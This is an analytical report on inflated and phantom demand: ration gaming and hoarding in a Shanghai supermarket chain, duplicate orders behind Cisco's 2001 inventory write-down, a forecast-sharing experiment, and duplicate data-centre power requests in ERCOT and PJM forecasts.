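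Chen, Drezner and colleagues assume free returns and report that this assumption made little difference in their simulations. However, Chatfield and Pritchard (2013), in *Returns and the bullwhip effect*, simulated a chain with several stages and found that allowing returns made the bullwhip effect significantly larger. Smaller swings in orders don't necessarily cost less, because orders vary less without returns partly because the buyer is stuck with the surplus. When returns are allowed, the supplier can end up with the surplus instead, as in the seed-corn trade modelled by Goncalves (2003) in *Investigating the Causes of Returns in the Seed Supply Chain*, where dealers hoarded seed and sent large amounts back.

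A single shop's error also has less effect on a warehouse that supplies many shops. If 73 shops each sell 100 units a day, an extra 180 from one of them adds only 2.5 percent to the warehouse's demand that day. The danger is greater when many shops over-order at once, as they may in a shortage.

### Rationing and hoarding

When a product is scarce, a supplier may fill the same percentage of every customer's order. Customers may then inflate their orders to get a larger share, which researchers call ration gaming. Suppose three shops each need 100 units and the supplier has 150. If they order honestly, each gets 50. If one orders 300, it gets 90 and the others get 30 each. If all three order 300, each still gets 50, but the supplier sees orders for 900 units, although the shops need only 300.

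Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer in this way, according to Lee and colleagues. Orders surged, and managers couldn't tell how many were genuine. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled orders, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, point out that neither this account nor those of duplicate orders at Cisco measured how much of the demand was false. They looked for firmer evidence at China's sixth-largest supermarket chain, whose Shanghai distribution centre supplied 73 large stores. Their data cover 1,370 days and 3,251 products, with the same item in two stores counted as two products. There are 123 distinct items, all non-perishable, such as detergent, shampoo and toilet paper.

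Each morning, software suggested an order for every product, using average sales over the previous 35 days and nine other inputs. The distribution centre's stock wasn't among the inputs, but store staff could see it on the ordering screen. They changed about 10 percent of the suggested orders.

When the centre's stock of an item was in its lowest tenth, it filled only 36 percent of orders, compared with 95 percent at other times. The stores ordered 31 percent more often when stock was that low. Of the 61 stores with enough data to compare, 60 showed this pattern.

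The stores were stocking up before the centre ran out. Bray and colleagues compare this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. The stores had no reason to exaggerate how much they wanted, because the centre filled orders in the sequence it received them, almost always in full or not at all. An exaggerated order would have brought a store goods it didn't want.

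Their theoretical model shows how a run can start all at once. In an example with the newsvendor costs used earlier, 4 for each leftover and 6 for each missed sale, each store expects to sell nine more units of a product before it goes out of fashion. While the centre can replace every sale immediately, a store needs only one unit in stock. A store that could never reorder would want eight, because the chance of selling the eighth is 43 percent and a unit is worth stocking if that chance is at least 40 percent. The 73 stores would therefore need 7 more units each, 511 in total. When the centre's stock falls to 511, they all order at once and empty it, though the real runs were much milder.

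### Separating hoarding from ordinary demand

A rise in customer demand could produce the same pattern, since it would run down the centre's stock and make the stores order more. Bray and colleagues therefore controlled for each store's own stock when comparing orders. They repeated the comparison 16 times with different combinations of other controls, including prices, recent sales and the following week's sales, which stood in for what staff might have expected. In every version, stores were 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points more likely to order when the centre was nearly out of stock.

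The pattern was also stronger where hoarding would be more useful. The difference was between 5.0 and 7.3 points for the quarter of items that the centre rationed most, and at most 1.4 points for the quarter it rationed least. Two store managers confirmed in interviews that their staff timed orders to avoid shortages, and both considered this part of the job.

To measure how much hoarding increased the bullwhip effect, the researchers estimated each store's costs for deliveries, missed sales and stored goods. They then simulated how the stores would order if they couldn't see the centre's stock and expected the centre to fill a constant share of their orders. Compared with this simulation, hoarding raised the measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent. The measure for total orders of each item increased the most, because all the stores reacted to the same stock figure and their orders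 rose together.

Most of the bullwhip effect in this chain came from order batching. For the typical product, the standard deviation of orders was 4.9 times that of demand. One milkshake sold between zero and six packs a day but arrived in multiples of nine. Forecasting probably added little, because with a 35-day average and a target covering two days, the rule derived above would turn 100 extra sales into an order for only 106.

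The study is strong evidence that buyers hoard when they expect a shortage, but not that anyone misled a forecasting model. The stores were protecting themselves and wanted the goods they ordered. The researchers also didn't estimate the cost of the extra variability or test whether the centre's planners mistook the hoarding for higher customer demand.

### Trucks, warehouses and expiry dates

A sudden surplus requires extra trucks before it requires extra storage space. Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example normally receives 100 units a day in a truck that holds 150. After the false sales, it orders 424 units and needs three trucks. Five days later, it needs none. Lee and colleagues report that companies with such swings in orders pay premium freight rates, run factories overtime and then leave them idle, and damage more goods in handling. A company must also decide whether to keep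 enough trucks and workers for an average day or for the busiest one.

If only two trucks are available, 124 units have to wait or take space from something else. A false order for detergent could then leave a shop without nappies that customers want. The shop would pay an overage cost on the detergent and an underage cost on the nappies, and someone investigating the shortage would find nothing wrong with the nappy forecast.

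The warehouse receives 324 extra units and sends 180 of them to the shop, so it holds 144 too many for about five days. At normal sales of 100 a day, this adds almost a day and a half to each carton's time in storage. That delay hardly matters for shampoo, but fresh food could lose much of its remaining shelf life. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (2024) gives the example of chicken wings, where swings in supply wasted large amounts of food even though the market later settled down.

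### Sharing sales and stock data

Suppliers can keep inflated orders out of their forecasts by using the shops' sales data. Suppose a shop adds 100 units to its order but sells no more than usual. A warehouse that forecasts from orders raises its own order by 180 units, while one that forecasts from shop sales raises it by only 100, to replace the extra units it sent.

Sharing data protects much less against false sales, because the false figures enter both forecasts. In the original example, sharing would reduce the warehouse's extra order from 324 to 260. Chen, Drezner and colleagues show that the benefit of sharing grows with the length of the chain. If three stages have the same L and p, the variance of orders at the third is 17 times that of customer demand with shared data and at least 58 times without it. Sharing also helps only if staff use the data. Those who allocated stock at the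 Shanghai centre could see every store's sales and stock but generally ignored them.

Lee and colleagues recommend that suppliers also tell customers about their stock and capacity, so that customers worry less about shortages. Bray and colleagues found that seeing the supplier's stock made hoarding worse, and recommend hiding it. The two views are compatible if customers often imagine shortages that don't exist, since accurate information would then reassure them. Lee and colleagues accept that information isn't enough when shortages are real, as they were in Shanghai.

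Hiding the stock figure would probably help less in practice than in the simulation. The simulation keeps constant the share of orders that stores expect to succeed, but real staff would notice rejections. Half of the rationing periods lasted at least five days, long enough for a store to work out that the centre was running low.

### Smoothing and capping orders

A forecast that uses more days reacts less to any one of them. If the shop averaged 20 days of sales instead of 5, the 100 false sales would raise its order by 120 instead of 180, but the shop would also respond more slowly to a genuine increase. Some amplification would remain, because a moving average combined with this kind of target always produces a bullwhip effect, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025).

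Each day, the shop could also order only part of the gap between its stock and its target. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, simulated this in a four-stage semiconductor supply chain. Ordering 30 percent of the gap reduced the growth in variance along the chain by 96 percent, from a factor of 427 to 16. But the distributor, the stage closest to the customer, was almost always short of stock, and its costs rose from 293 to 2,377.

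The rule itself probably causes much of that shortage. A company that orders 30 percent of the gap each week needs a permanent gap of 333 units to order 100 units a week, compared with 100 under the ordinary rule, so its stock settles 233 units lower. Raising the target by 233 units would correct this, so the result is evidence against that particular rule, not smoothing in general. The best rule also depends on how much a missing unit costs relative to a surplus one. At the last stage of the chain, ordering half the gap was cheaper than ordering all of it when a missing unit cost twice as much as a surplus one, but more expensive when it cost five times as much.

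Smoothing delays false demand but doesn't remove it. After the 100 false sales, a shop that ordered 30 percent of the gap would add 54 units on the first day instead of 180, but about 150 over five days. A shop that normally ordered 100 units and capped its orders at 130 would add 30 a day, also 150 over five days. Either method gives staff time to find the error before most of the goods arrive, if someone looks into the unusual order.

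A cap has to leave room for real increases in demand. Arief tested the extreme case, a fixed order every week, which eliminated the bullwhip effect but left the last stage with a backlog in 97 percent of weeks. A cap on the size of each order wouldn't have stopped the hoarding in China, because those stores hoarded mainly by ordering more often.

### Allocation by past sales

A supplier can remove the incentive to exaggerate orders by rationing scarce goods according to past sales. In the example with three shops, each would get 50 units no matter how much it ordered. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors had long used this method and that Hewlett-Packard was adopting it.

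The method works only if customers can't easily inflate the sales record. A shop that expected a shortage next month could build up its history now by placing fake orders with itself or buying more than it needed, much as the paper mills drew extra power while the grid operator was measuring their baselines. Using a longer record makes this more expensive, but it also puts new or growing shops at a disadvantage, because their past sales understate what they need.

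Suppliers can also penalize false orders. Generous return policies encourage exaggeration because customers can return the excess for free. Lee and colleagues report that some computer manufacturers had begun to enforce stricter cancellation terms. These terms discourage customers from placing orders they plan to cancel, but they wouldn't have changed much at the Chinese stores, which intended to keep what they ordered.

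## Overstated orders and forecasts: Cisco's 2001 write-down and laboratory tests

Unlike the Shanghai stores, some customers facing a shortage may place the same order with several distributors, take the first delivery and cancel the rest. Each order looks genuine to the manufacturer, which may buy parts for all of them. The best-known suspected case is Cisco, a US maker of internet routers and switches, which wrote off more than $2 billion of excess stock and purchase commitments in 2001.

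### What Cisco reported

Cisco (2001) told investors on 16 April that demand had exceeded its expectations for most of 2000 and that it had kept adding stock and capacity to meet it. Some parts had been scarce, and Cisco explained in its annual report that it had stockpiled certain parts with long delivery times and committed to buying more, based on its own demand forecasts.

In November 2000, Cisco's orders were over 70 percent higher than a year earlier, but within a few months they were 30 percent lower. On 8 May, Cisco (2001) reported quarterly sales of $4.73 billion, down 29 percent from $6.7 billion in the previous quarter.

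Accounts of the episode put the excess-inventory charge at either $2.5 billion or $2.2 billion. The higher figure is Cisco's estimate from its April update, twelve days before the quarter ended. The Star-Bulletin (2001), a Honolulu newspaper, still printed it on the day of the results. Cisco recorded a charge of $2.249 billion. The company had expected to hold about $1.6 billion of inventory after the charge but reported $1.9 billion, so it may have written off less than planned. The charge still exceeded the quarter's cost of sales, $2.15 billion.

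The charge covered goods in storage and parts that Cisco had promised to buy. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what had happened to them by 28 July, three months later. The last column shows how much better each outcome was than Cisco had assumed.

| | Part of the charge | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments settled | 329 | 129 |
| Stock scrapped | 105 | 0 |
| Stock sold | 89 | 9 |
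| Stock used | 49 | 49 |
| Still in reserve | 1,677 | |

Cisco had sold or used only about 6 percent of the total, and it did not expect to use the rest. The recoveries reduced the net charge to $2.06 billion. Cisco recorded further benefits from the excess inventory in the next quarter and in the quarter after that (Cisco, 2002), so the final loss was probably somewhat smaller.

In the half-year before the charge, Cisco set aside $338 million for inventory losses, up from $154 million a year earlier. The increase was a warning sign, since sales growth of about 60 percent over the same period accounts for only part of it.

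### Two orders for one machine

Cisco had a reputation for information systems that tracked the market in real time. According to the logistics magazine MHL News, those systems did not account for customers and resellers who got tired of waiting and began ordering from several distributors at once.

In *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005), Armony and Plambeck model a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. A customer whose distributor has run out may try the other one. If both have run out, the customer may order from both, then cancel the remaining order when one arrives. Customers who wait too long cancel all their orders and leave. The manufacturer sees every order and cancellation but doesn't know that some customers order twice.

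It therefore overestimates demand by

true demand × share of customers willing to order twice × share of time both distributors are out

The manufacturer also overestimates how quickly customers give up. It calculates this rate by dividing the number of cancellations by the total time that orders spend waiting. When a customer receives a product and cancels a duplicate order, the manufacturer counts the cancellation as a lost sale.

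Suppose each distributor has 100 customers a week and keeps up to 10 units in stock, and the manufacturer can make 200 units a week. Every customer is willing to order twice, and those who have to wait give up after four working hours on average. Under the model's formulas, both distributors are out of stock 23 percent of the time.

| | What happens | What the manufacturer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly demand | 200 customers | 246 customers |
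| Weekly lost sales | 8 | 54 |
| Average wait before giving up | 4 hours | just over 1 hour |

The manufacturer overestimates both how many customers it has and how many of them a short delay drives away, which makes extra capacity look more valuable than it is.

### Too little capacity, then too much

The manufacturer also mistakenly treats the distributors as having separate customers, which can lead it to build too little. Customers who will buy from either distributor turn the two stocks into a shared pool. When capacity is tight, an extra unit is worth more in a shared pool than in separate stocks, because it is less likely to sit on one distributor's shelf while the other turns customers away. The extra unit is worth less in the pool when capacity is plentiful, because the pool already serves nearly everyone.

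The next table shows a manufacturer that repeatedly estimates demand and then adjusts its capacity. Demand and stock are the same as before, but customers now cancel at once if neither distributor can deliver, as in Armony and Plambeck's numerical tests. A unit of weekly capacity costs 80 percent of the profit on one sale. At that cost, it isn't worth serving everyone, and the best capacity is 180 units a week.

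| Current capacity | Time both distributors are out | Apparent demand | Next capacity chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.2% | 200 | 177 |
| 177 | 12% | 225 | 199 |
| 199 | 5% | 210 | 186 |
| 186 | 9% | 218 | 193 |
| 190 (long run) | 7% | 215 | 190 |

At 250 units, shortages are rare, so there are few duplicate orders and the demand estimate is almost right. Only the mistake about separate customers matters, and the manufacturer cuts capacity slightly too far. The cut causes shortages, which lead to duplicate orders, and the manufacturer responds to demand that doesn't exist. Capacity settles about 6 percent too high. In one of Armony and Plambeck's examples, according to MHL News, it was 20 percent too high.

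The manufacturer can't correct the error by collecting more data of the same kind, because a longer record would give the same inflated estimate and only make it look more precise.

### Duplicate orders or the downturn

Armony and Plambeck conclude that estimation errors caused Cisco's write-off and that the write-off "cannot be blamed entirely on the economic downturn". Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, mainly blamed the economy and customers' cuts in capital spending. Some customers and analysts quoted by eWeek blamed a sales force that had become used to taking orders instead of selling.

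The model is weak evidence about Cisco. It shows that a manufacturer can build too much even when demand is stable, but it uses none of Cisco's order data. It also concerns production capacity, while Cisco's charge was for parts and purchase commitments. Plambeck herself called the model "not very realistic" and said that many factors had affected Cisco's results. But she claimed in the same interview that the losses would have been much smaller if managers had recognised the double orders.

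A downturn alone could have produced a surplus of this size, without any duplicate orders. Cisco's quarterly sales fell by about $2 billion. At its ratio of costs to sales, the products it no longer sold would have cost $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion each quarter. If Cisco had kept buying parts at the old rate, it would have built up a surplus of about $2.25 billion in seven and a half to nine months, or sooner if it had been buying for further growth.

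Duplicate orders could still have made the downturn harder to see coming and the fall look steeper. Suppose that at the peak, customers place 100 genuine orders and 25 duplicates a month. Bookings are 125, and the company buys parts for that many. Genuine orders then drop to 80 a month. As supplies improve, customers also stop ordering twice and cancel 25 duplicates still outstanding. If the company subtracts cancellations from new orders, bookings fall to 55, and a 20 percent fall in real demand looks like a 56 percent fall.

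Sales figures are less prone to this distortion because a duplicate order cancelled before delivery never becomes a sale. The 29 percent fall in Cisco's sales is therefore good evidence that real demand dropped sharply. Duplicate orders probably added to Cisco's surplus. Their share of the $2.2 billion is unknown because, as Bray and colleagues pointed out, nobody has published a count of them.

### A free forecast in the laboratory

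A customer can also overstate its needs in a forecast, before ordering anything. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011), Özer, Zheng and Chen tested whether suppliers believe a customer's forecast when it costs nothing to send and they can't check it.

Participants played a supplier or a manufacturer, with roles and anonymous partners assigned at random in each round. The supplier built capacity at 60 per unit and sold to the manufacturer at 75, and the manufacturer resold at 100. Demand was the sum of two random amounts, one between 100 and 400 and the other between −75 and 75. The manufacturer saw the first amount, its private forecast, and reported it to the supplier, truthfully or not. The supplier then chose its capacity, and the manufacturer ordered after learning actual demand. These figures are for the condition with high capacity costs and high uncertainty, one of four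 that the researchers tested.

The supplier faces a newsvendor decision in which each unit of unmet demand costs it 15 and each unit of idle capacity costs it 60. If it knew the manufacturer's forecast, its best capacity would be 45 units below that forecast. The manufacturer earns 25 on each unit it sells and pays nothing for idle capacity, so it wants the supplier to build more. If the supplier believed the manufacturer's reports, the manufacturer would always send a high one. Standard theory therefore predicts that the reports carry no information and that the supplier ignores them.

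Both sides would do badly in that case. A supplier with no information would build 159 units every round and earn an average profit of about 1,720, and the manufacturer would earn about 3,760. With honest reports that the supplier believed, the supplier would average 2,850 and the manufacturer 5,050.

The participants did much better than the theory predicts. Manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers who received higher reports built more. In *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*, Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated the condition that had shown the smallest effect in the original study, where it had only eight participants. They tested 46 people at Cornell and 44 at Michigan, over 30 rounds instead of 100 because the pandemic had made recruitment difficult.

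| | Original, first 30 rounds | Cornell | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in report when the forecast is 100 higher | 64 | 72 | 75 |
| Rise in capacity when the report is 100 higher | 66 | 61 | 59 |

The theory predicts zero in every cell. Both relationships were statistically significant at both universities.

The replication's fitted lines show that manufacturers with a forecast of 250, the middle of the range, typically reported about 287 at Cornell and 276 at Michigan, overstating it by 15 and 10 percent. Manufacturers with low forecasts exaggerated most. At Cornell, a forecast of 100 became a report of about 180, while a forecast of 400 became about 395, perhaps because there was little room to report a higher number.

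The same calculation doesn't work for the original data, because the published constants for the two lines appear to be swapped. With the constants as printed, a manufacturer with a forecast of 250 would report only 223, against its own interest. Switching them gives a report of about 323, an overstatement of 29 percent.

Suppliers discounted the reports, but not enough. With a true forecast of 250, their most profitable capacity was 205. A Cornell supplier who fully believed the typical report would have built 242, and the typical supplier built about 222. At Michigan the figures were 231 and 212. Suppliers therefore corrected for between half and three quarters of the exaggeration, assuming that they would have chosen the most profitable capacity if the reports had been accurate. At Cornell, the remaining error cost the supplier about 2 percent of its expected profit, while fully believing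 the report would have cost 12 percent.

Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Özer and colleagues attribute the cooperation to trust and a reluctance to lie, both of which vary by degree. Customers competing for the same scarce stock may be less honest. *Information Reliability in Supply Chains* describes experiments with several retailers, in which competition for inventory and uncertain demand both made forecast sharing less effective. Managers misreported even in rounds when they had identical information about demand and a false report could be exposed by comparing it with another manager's.

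### Making an overstatement expensive

A manufacturer that knows who its final customers are can match two orders that the same customer placed at about the same time. Armony and Plambeck show that subtracting one order and one cancellation for each matched pair corrects the estimates. In the earlier example, this brings 246 orders back to 200 and 54 cancellations back to 8. Matching becomes harder with many distributors. Plambeck said Intel and other chip companies considered their bookings data irrelevant because they couldn't separate duplicates from real demand.

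A capacity reservation contract can discourage false orders by charging the customer a fee for each unit of capacity it reserves but doesn't use. In the laboratory game, the manufacturer would then have an underage cost of 25 and an overage cost equal to the fee. The table shows how much the manufacturer would reserve with a forecast of 250 if the supplier had to build all the reserved capacity.

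| Fee per unused unit | Units reserved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 325 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 37.50 | 235 |
| 60 | 219 |

A small fee leaves most of the exaggeration in place. At a fee of 37.50, the manufacturer reserves 235 units, which is also the capacity that maximises the two firms' combined profit. The manufacturer's expected profit is then 5,125 and the supplier's is 3,075, both higher than with honest reports and no fee. The manufacturer always reserves 15 units less than it expects to need, so the supplier can work out the forecast from the reservation without having to judge whether the manufacturer is honest.

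Setting the right fee requires knowing both firms' costs and how uncertain demand is. A fee of 60 would fully protect the supplier against idle capacity, but the manufacturer would reserve too little and lose worthwhile sales.

Deposits and cancellation fees discourage duplicate orders in a similar way, provided the customer loses money by cancelling. If a second order is likely to bring a machine a week sooner, and that week is worth $500, a $100 cancellation fee won't stop the customer from placing it. A refundable deposit does even less, because the customer loses only the interest. For a customer who borrows at 6 percent, even paying the full price of a $10,000 router two months early costs only about $100.

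Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can punish exaggeration without a fee. If a supplier in the game believes every report until it catches a lie and ignores all reports afterwards, a large overstatement gains the manufacturer about 1,200 in one round, then costs it about 1,300 in every later one. Honesty is more profitable if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But the supplier sees only actual demand, which can be up to 75 units above or below an honest forecast. It would need ten or twenty rounds to distinguish a habit of adding 30 units from chance. A customer that expects one severe shortage may also not care what happens ten rounds later.

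Some evidence of such punishment comes from a real market. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* follows a buyer of custom-made production equipment and its suppliers. It measures forecast inflation as the share of orders that the buyer forecast but never placed, and compares the buyer's forecasting record with how well suppliers met its requested delivery dates. It finds that the suppliers penalised the buyer. This informal penalty required no contract, but it did not compensate suppliers for equipment they had already begun to build.

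According to Cisco's annual report, selling through distributors made the mix of products and the timing of orders harder to forecast, and distributors generally had the right to return stock. A distributor that ordered too much could therefore pass much of the overage cost back to Cisco. Cisco couldn't do the same with its own suppliers, and it used about $200 million of its reserve to settle commitments for parts it no longer needed, even after negotiating better terms than it had expected.

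## Duplicate data-centre requests and electricity planning in the United States

A developer planning one data centre may ask several electricity utilities for a connection, then build wherever power is available first. This resembles the double ordering in Armony and Plambeck's model, although the suppliers here plan years ahead. Each utility may add the project to its demand forecast, and regional planners use those forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to buy and where to build power lines.

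Most of this duplication is a hedge, not an attack, because developers want one connection and don't know which utility can provide it soonest. Developers aren't paid for an inflated forecast, whereas the paper mills earned money directly from their inflated demand-response baselines. An inflated forecast may even cost a developer money, because the data centre will buy power from the same grid.

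### How a request enters the forecast

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, builds its long-term forecast in two parts. The base forecast covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar panels and large customers already on the grid. In April 2026, it showed peak demand rising from 98,087 megawatts that year to 111,318 in 2032, according to *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (Sinha, 2026). ERCOT then adds the large and medium-sized loads that transmission companies report they expect to connect. These loads raised the forecast 2032 peak to 367,790 megawatts, more than four times the record at the time, and made up about 70 percent of the new total.

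A new data centre has no past electricity use, so forecasts of its demand depend on what customers tell their utilities. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) lists signed contracts and letters from utility officers among the inputs to these forecasts. The Texas Tribune reports that a company only had to fill out an information form to join ERCOT's connection queue.

The forecast was too high even for its first summer. It put the 2026 peak at about 112,000 megawatts, while ERCOT expected between 90,500 and 98,000, according to Utility Dive. Texas set a new demand record in July 2026, but its highest demand so far is a little over 90,000 megawatts. Most of the error came from the reported loads, which added about 14,000 megawatts to the base forecast. Duplicate requests could explain that part of the error, but so could late construction.

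### Why utilities don't notice the duplicates

*The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place* (Levy, 2025) reports that Texas lawmakers and the grid operator PJM have both found data-centre developers filing duplicate requests with several utilities. PJM, which covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, says developers often keep their other requests secret for competitive reasons. Levy found no standard way for utilities to check such projects.

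Other requests are speculative. Some developers have no financing or tenant and may not know what building a data centre involves. Speculative and duplicate requests both inflate the forecast but call for different checks. Asking for proof of financing can expose a project that nobody will build, but not a duplicate request, because the project behind it is real.

Utilities may also have little reason to check requests closely. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household electricity customers, argues in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* that transmission companies gain from high forecasts, because they earn a return on the lines they build while their customers bear the risk of building too much. This argument explains why a utility might accept a doubtful request, but it isn't evidence that any utility padded its forecast.

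### One project in three forecasts

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a 300-megawatt data centre and asks three utilities in the same region for a connection. There is an 80 percent chance it will build the data centre somewhere, so the region should plan for an average of 240 megawatts.

Each utility checks the project, correctly concludes that it has an 80 percent chance of going ahead, and adds 240 megawatts to its forecast. The regional operator adds the three forecasts together and gets 720. In general,

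regional forecast = number of requests × chance of building × size of project

If a developer requests 240 megawatts at each of three sites but will build only one data centre, and the sites are equally likely, each utility should add 80 megawatts to its forecast. To get the right total, each utility would have to divide the requested amount by the number of requests. A utility can investigate the developer's finances, but it can't work out the number of requests from its own records.

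The operator next buys capacity, which means paying power stations to be available in a future year. It holds an auction in which every successful seller gets the same price. Suppose that without the data centre, the region needs 20,000 megawatts and the price is $200 per megawatt for each day of the year. Suppose also that each further 100 megawatts raises that price by $5 and, for simplicity, that the operator buys no reserve.

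| Data-centre load in forecast | Capacity bought | Daily price per megawatt | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 MW | $200 | $1,460 million |
| 240 MW (correct average) | 20,240 MW | $212 | $1,566 million |
| 720 MW (three requests) | 20,720 MW | $236 | $1,785 million |

The genuine project adds $106 million to the annual cost, and the duplicates add another $219 million. Only $41 million of that pays for the 480 megawatts of unneeded capacity, while $177 million comes from the higher price on capacity the region needed anyway. In the newsvendor model, a surplus unit adds only its own overage cost, but here it also raises the price of the other units.

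Suppose one of the two utilities that lose the project has already built a $60 million line to the site. The operator can buy less capacity at the next auction, but the line will remain, and customers may pay for it over several decades. The higher capacity price may also have led someone to build a power station. If a regulated utility owns that station, its customers may have to cover the cost. If an independent company owns it, its investors are more likely to take the loss.

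Customers pay these costs through their bills. If 4 million households pay half of the extra capacity cost, each pays about $27 more that year. Households whose utility never gets the data centre also pay.

### Texas revises its forecast

ERCOT published its April forecast because state rules required it, while warning that the figure was probably too high. Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak* reports that ERCOT's release described the figure as a preliminary snapshot, not a prediction of what companies will build. Eli Rubin, an energy analyst at EBW Analytics Group, called a tripling of peak demand within three years "all but physically impossible".

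The regulators still needed a usable forecast. Courtney Hjaltman, a member of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, called the forecast "the backbone of so much of what we do here", according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*. In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to reduce the forecast.

One option was to multiply the requests by a historical success rate, calculated from data centres and similar projects that were due to start using power by March 2026. This method can correct for duplicates without identifying them, because a project with three requests would appear in the records as one success and two failures. But the correction would be too small if developers now file more duplicates than they used to. ERCOT had already used historical data to reduce utilities' projections in its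 previous forecast, which showed 60 gigawatts of additional demand by 2031, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025).

ERCOT recommended the other option, which was to count the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, its first grouped study of large customers. It had previously studied requests one at a time, and each new request nearby could make a finished study out of date. On 18 June, the commission chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to use only the most advanced projects in it (ERCOT, 2026).

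ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September, reported in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, shows how few of the requests had reached that stage.

| Group | Projects | Gigawatts requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base load: studies complete, full request accepted | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load: ERCOT will decide how much the grid can serve | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 191.8 gigawatts for the 362 projects in the first two groups. ERCOT warned that the numbers would change as developers disputed its decisions.

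Adding the 66.4 gigawatts to ERCOT's base forecast gives a 2032 peak of about 178 gigawatts, less than half the April figure. This estimate is rough, because some of those projects may already be in the base forecast and others may use less than they requested. ERCOT had planned to publish a final adjusted forecast in mid-August, but on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero. It does not appear to have published the forecast by early December.

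The unreliable forecast also disrupted other planning. The commission let ERCOT skip its May report on generating capacity and its 2026 regional transmission plan. For a preliminary submission to the national reliability organisation, ERCOT (2026) used a placeholder that combined its base forecast with the previous year's adjusted figure for large loads.

### Why the withdrawal rate is uncertain

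The size of the queue isn't enough to reliably estimate the withdrawal rate. In April, ERCOT (2026) counted requests for 445.8 gigawatts, of which 321 gigawatts had no studies and only 5.9 gigawatts (1.3 percent) were using power, but many of the other projects weren't due to start for years. By June, the queue had grown to about 474 gigawatts, so new requests were adding more gigawatts than any withdrawals removed.

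A project excluded from Batch Zero can enter a later group, so exclusion isn't a withdrawal either. HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT and representatives of data-centre companies agree that many projects in the queue will probably never go ahead, and it gives missing finance and missing tenants as the reasons. A success rate for requests would also understate the success rate for projects. In the invented example, two of the developer's three requests fail even though it builds its data centre.

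### Capacity costs in PJM

PJM adjusts its forecast to account for large new customers at the request of local utilities. In October 2025, the Maryland office added up the latest requests and compared the total with the adjustments in PJM's previous forecast.

| Increase from large loads | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In PJM's 2025 forecast | 19.3 GW | 32.8 GW | 48.5 GW |
| Requested for the 2026 forecast | 32.4 GW | 60.1 GW | 81.5 GW |

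The bottom row shows utilities' requests before PJM's review. The requests for 2030 equal 37 percent of PJM's peak demand in 2025.

The Maryland office argues that these figures are implausible. The US Department of Energy expected data centres to add 50 gigawatts nationwide by 2030, about 15 of them in PJM. Goldman Sachs's estimates imply about 7.5 gigawatts in PJM. The utilities were therefore asking for four to eight times as much as these outside forecasts. Both forecasts were published by mid-2025 and may now be too low, but a small revision would not close the gap.

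The office's argument about investment is weaker. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the data centres requested for 2028 would cost almost $1 trillion, compared with the $325 billion that the largest AI companies were on track to spend on US data centres in 2025. But developers would spread the $1 trillion over several years, and annual spending could keep growing.

PJM's capacity costs have risen sharply. Phillips reports in a personal newsletter, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, that PJM's July 2026 auction cleared at $325 per megawatt-day, the highest price the rules allowed, and produced $16.4 billion in charges. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of this to data centres, along with nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to Howland (2026) in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity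 auction costs*.

Capacity is only part of what customers pay. PJM's total wholesale power costs reached $56.7 billion by August, up 46 percent, and data-centre load made up 9 percent of the total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

### Real growth and phantom demand

The monitor's $6.3 billion is the best available estimate of what data centres added to the cost of the July auction, but it doesn't separate out the share due to phantom demand, which nobody appears to have measured. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Levy that nobody had examined the forecast closely enough to know "what's speculative, what's double-counting, what's real, what's not".

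To measure phantom demand's effect on the auction, someone would have to recalculate the auction twice, once without any data centres and once with only those that will actually use power. The first result would show the total effect of data centres, and the second would show how much of that effect comes from real demand and how much from phantom demand. But the second calculation needs a list of the projects that open on time, which won't be complete until the delivery year.

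The July auction reached its price cap and bought 138,318 megawatts, 6,831 fewer than PJM's reliability target. PJM estimated that the price would have been about $555 without the cap. If 3,000 megawatts of the forecast were phantom demand, removing them would still have left PJM about 3,800 megawatts short. The price would probably have stayed at the cap and PJM would have bought the same amount, so the phantom demand would have added nothing to the $16.4 billion. It could still have raised costs in an earlier auction, before prices reached the cap.

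Phantom demand could cost much more in PJM's next step, a special purchase of 15-year contracts to cover the shortage. PJM originally proposed buying the full 6,831 megawatts. At a maximum price of $555 per megawatt-day, each unneeded megawatt would cost about $3 million over the contract, so 1,000 megawatts of phantom demand would cost about $3 billion. Federal regulators accepted the plan in September but suspended it until February 2027, and PJM has since proposed changes.

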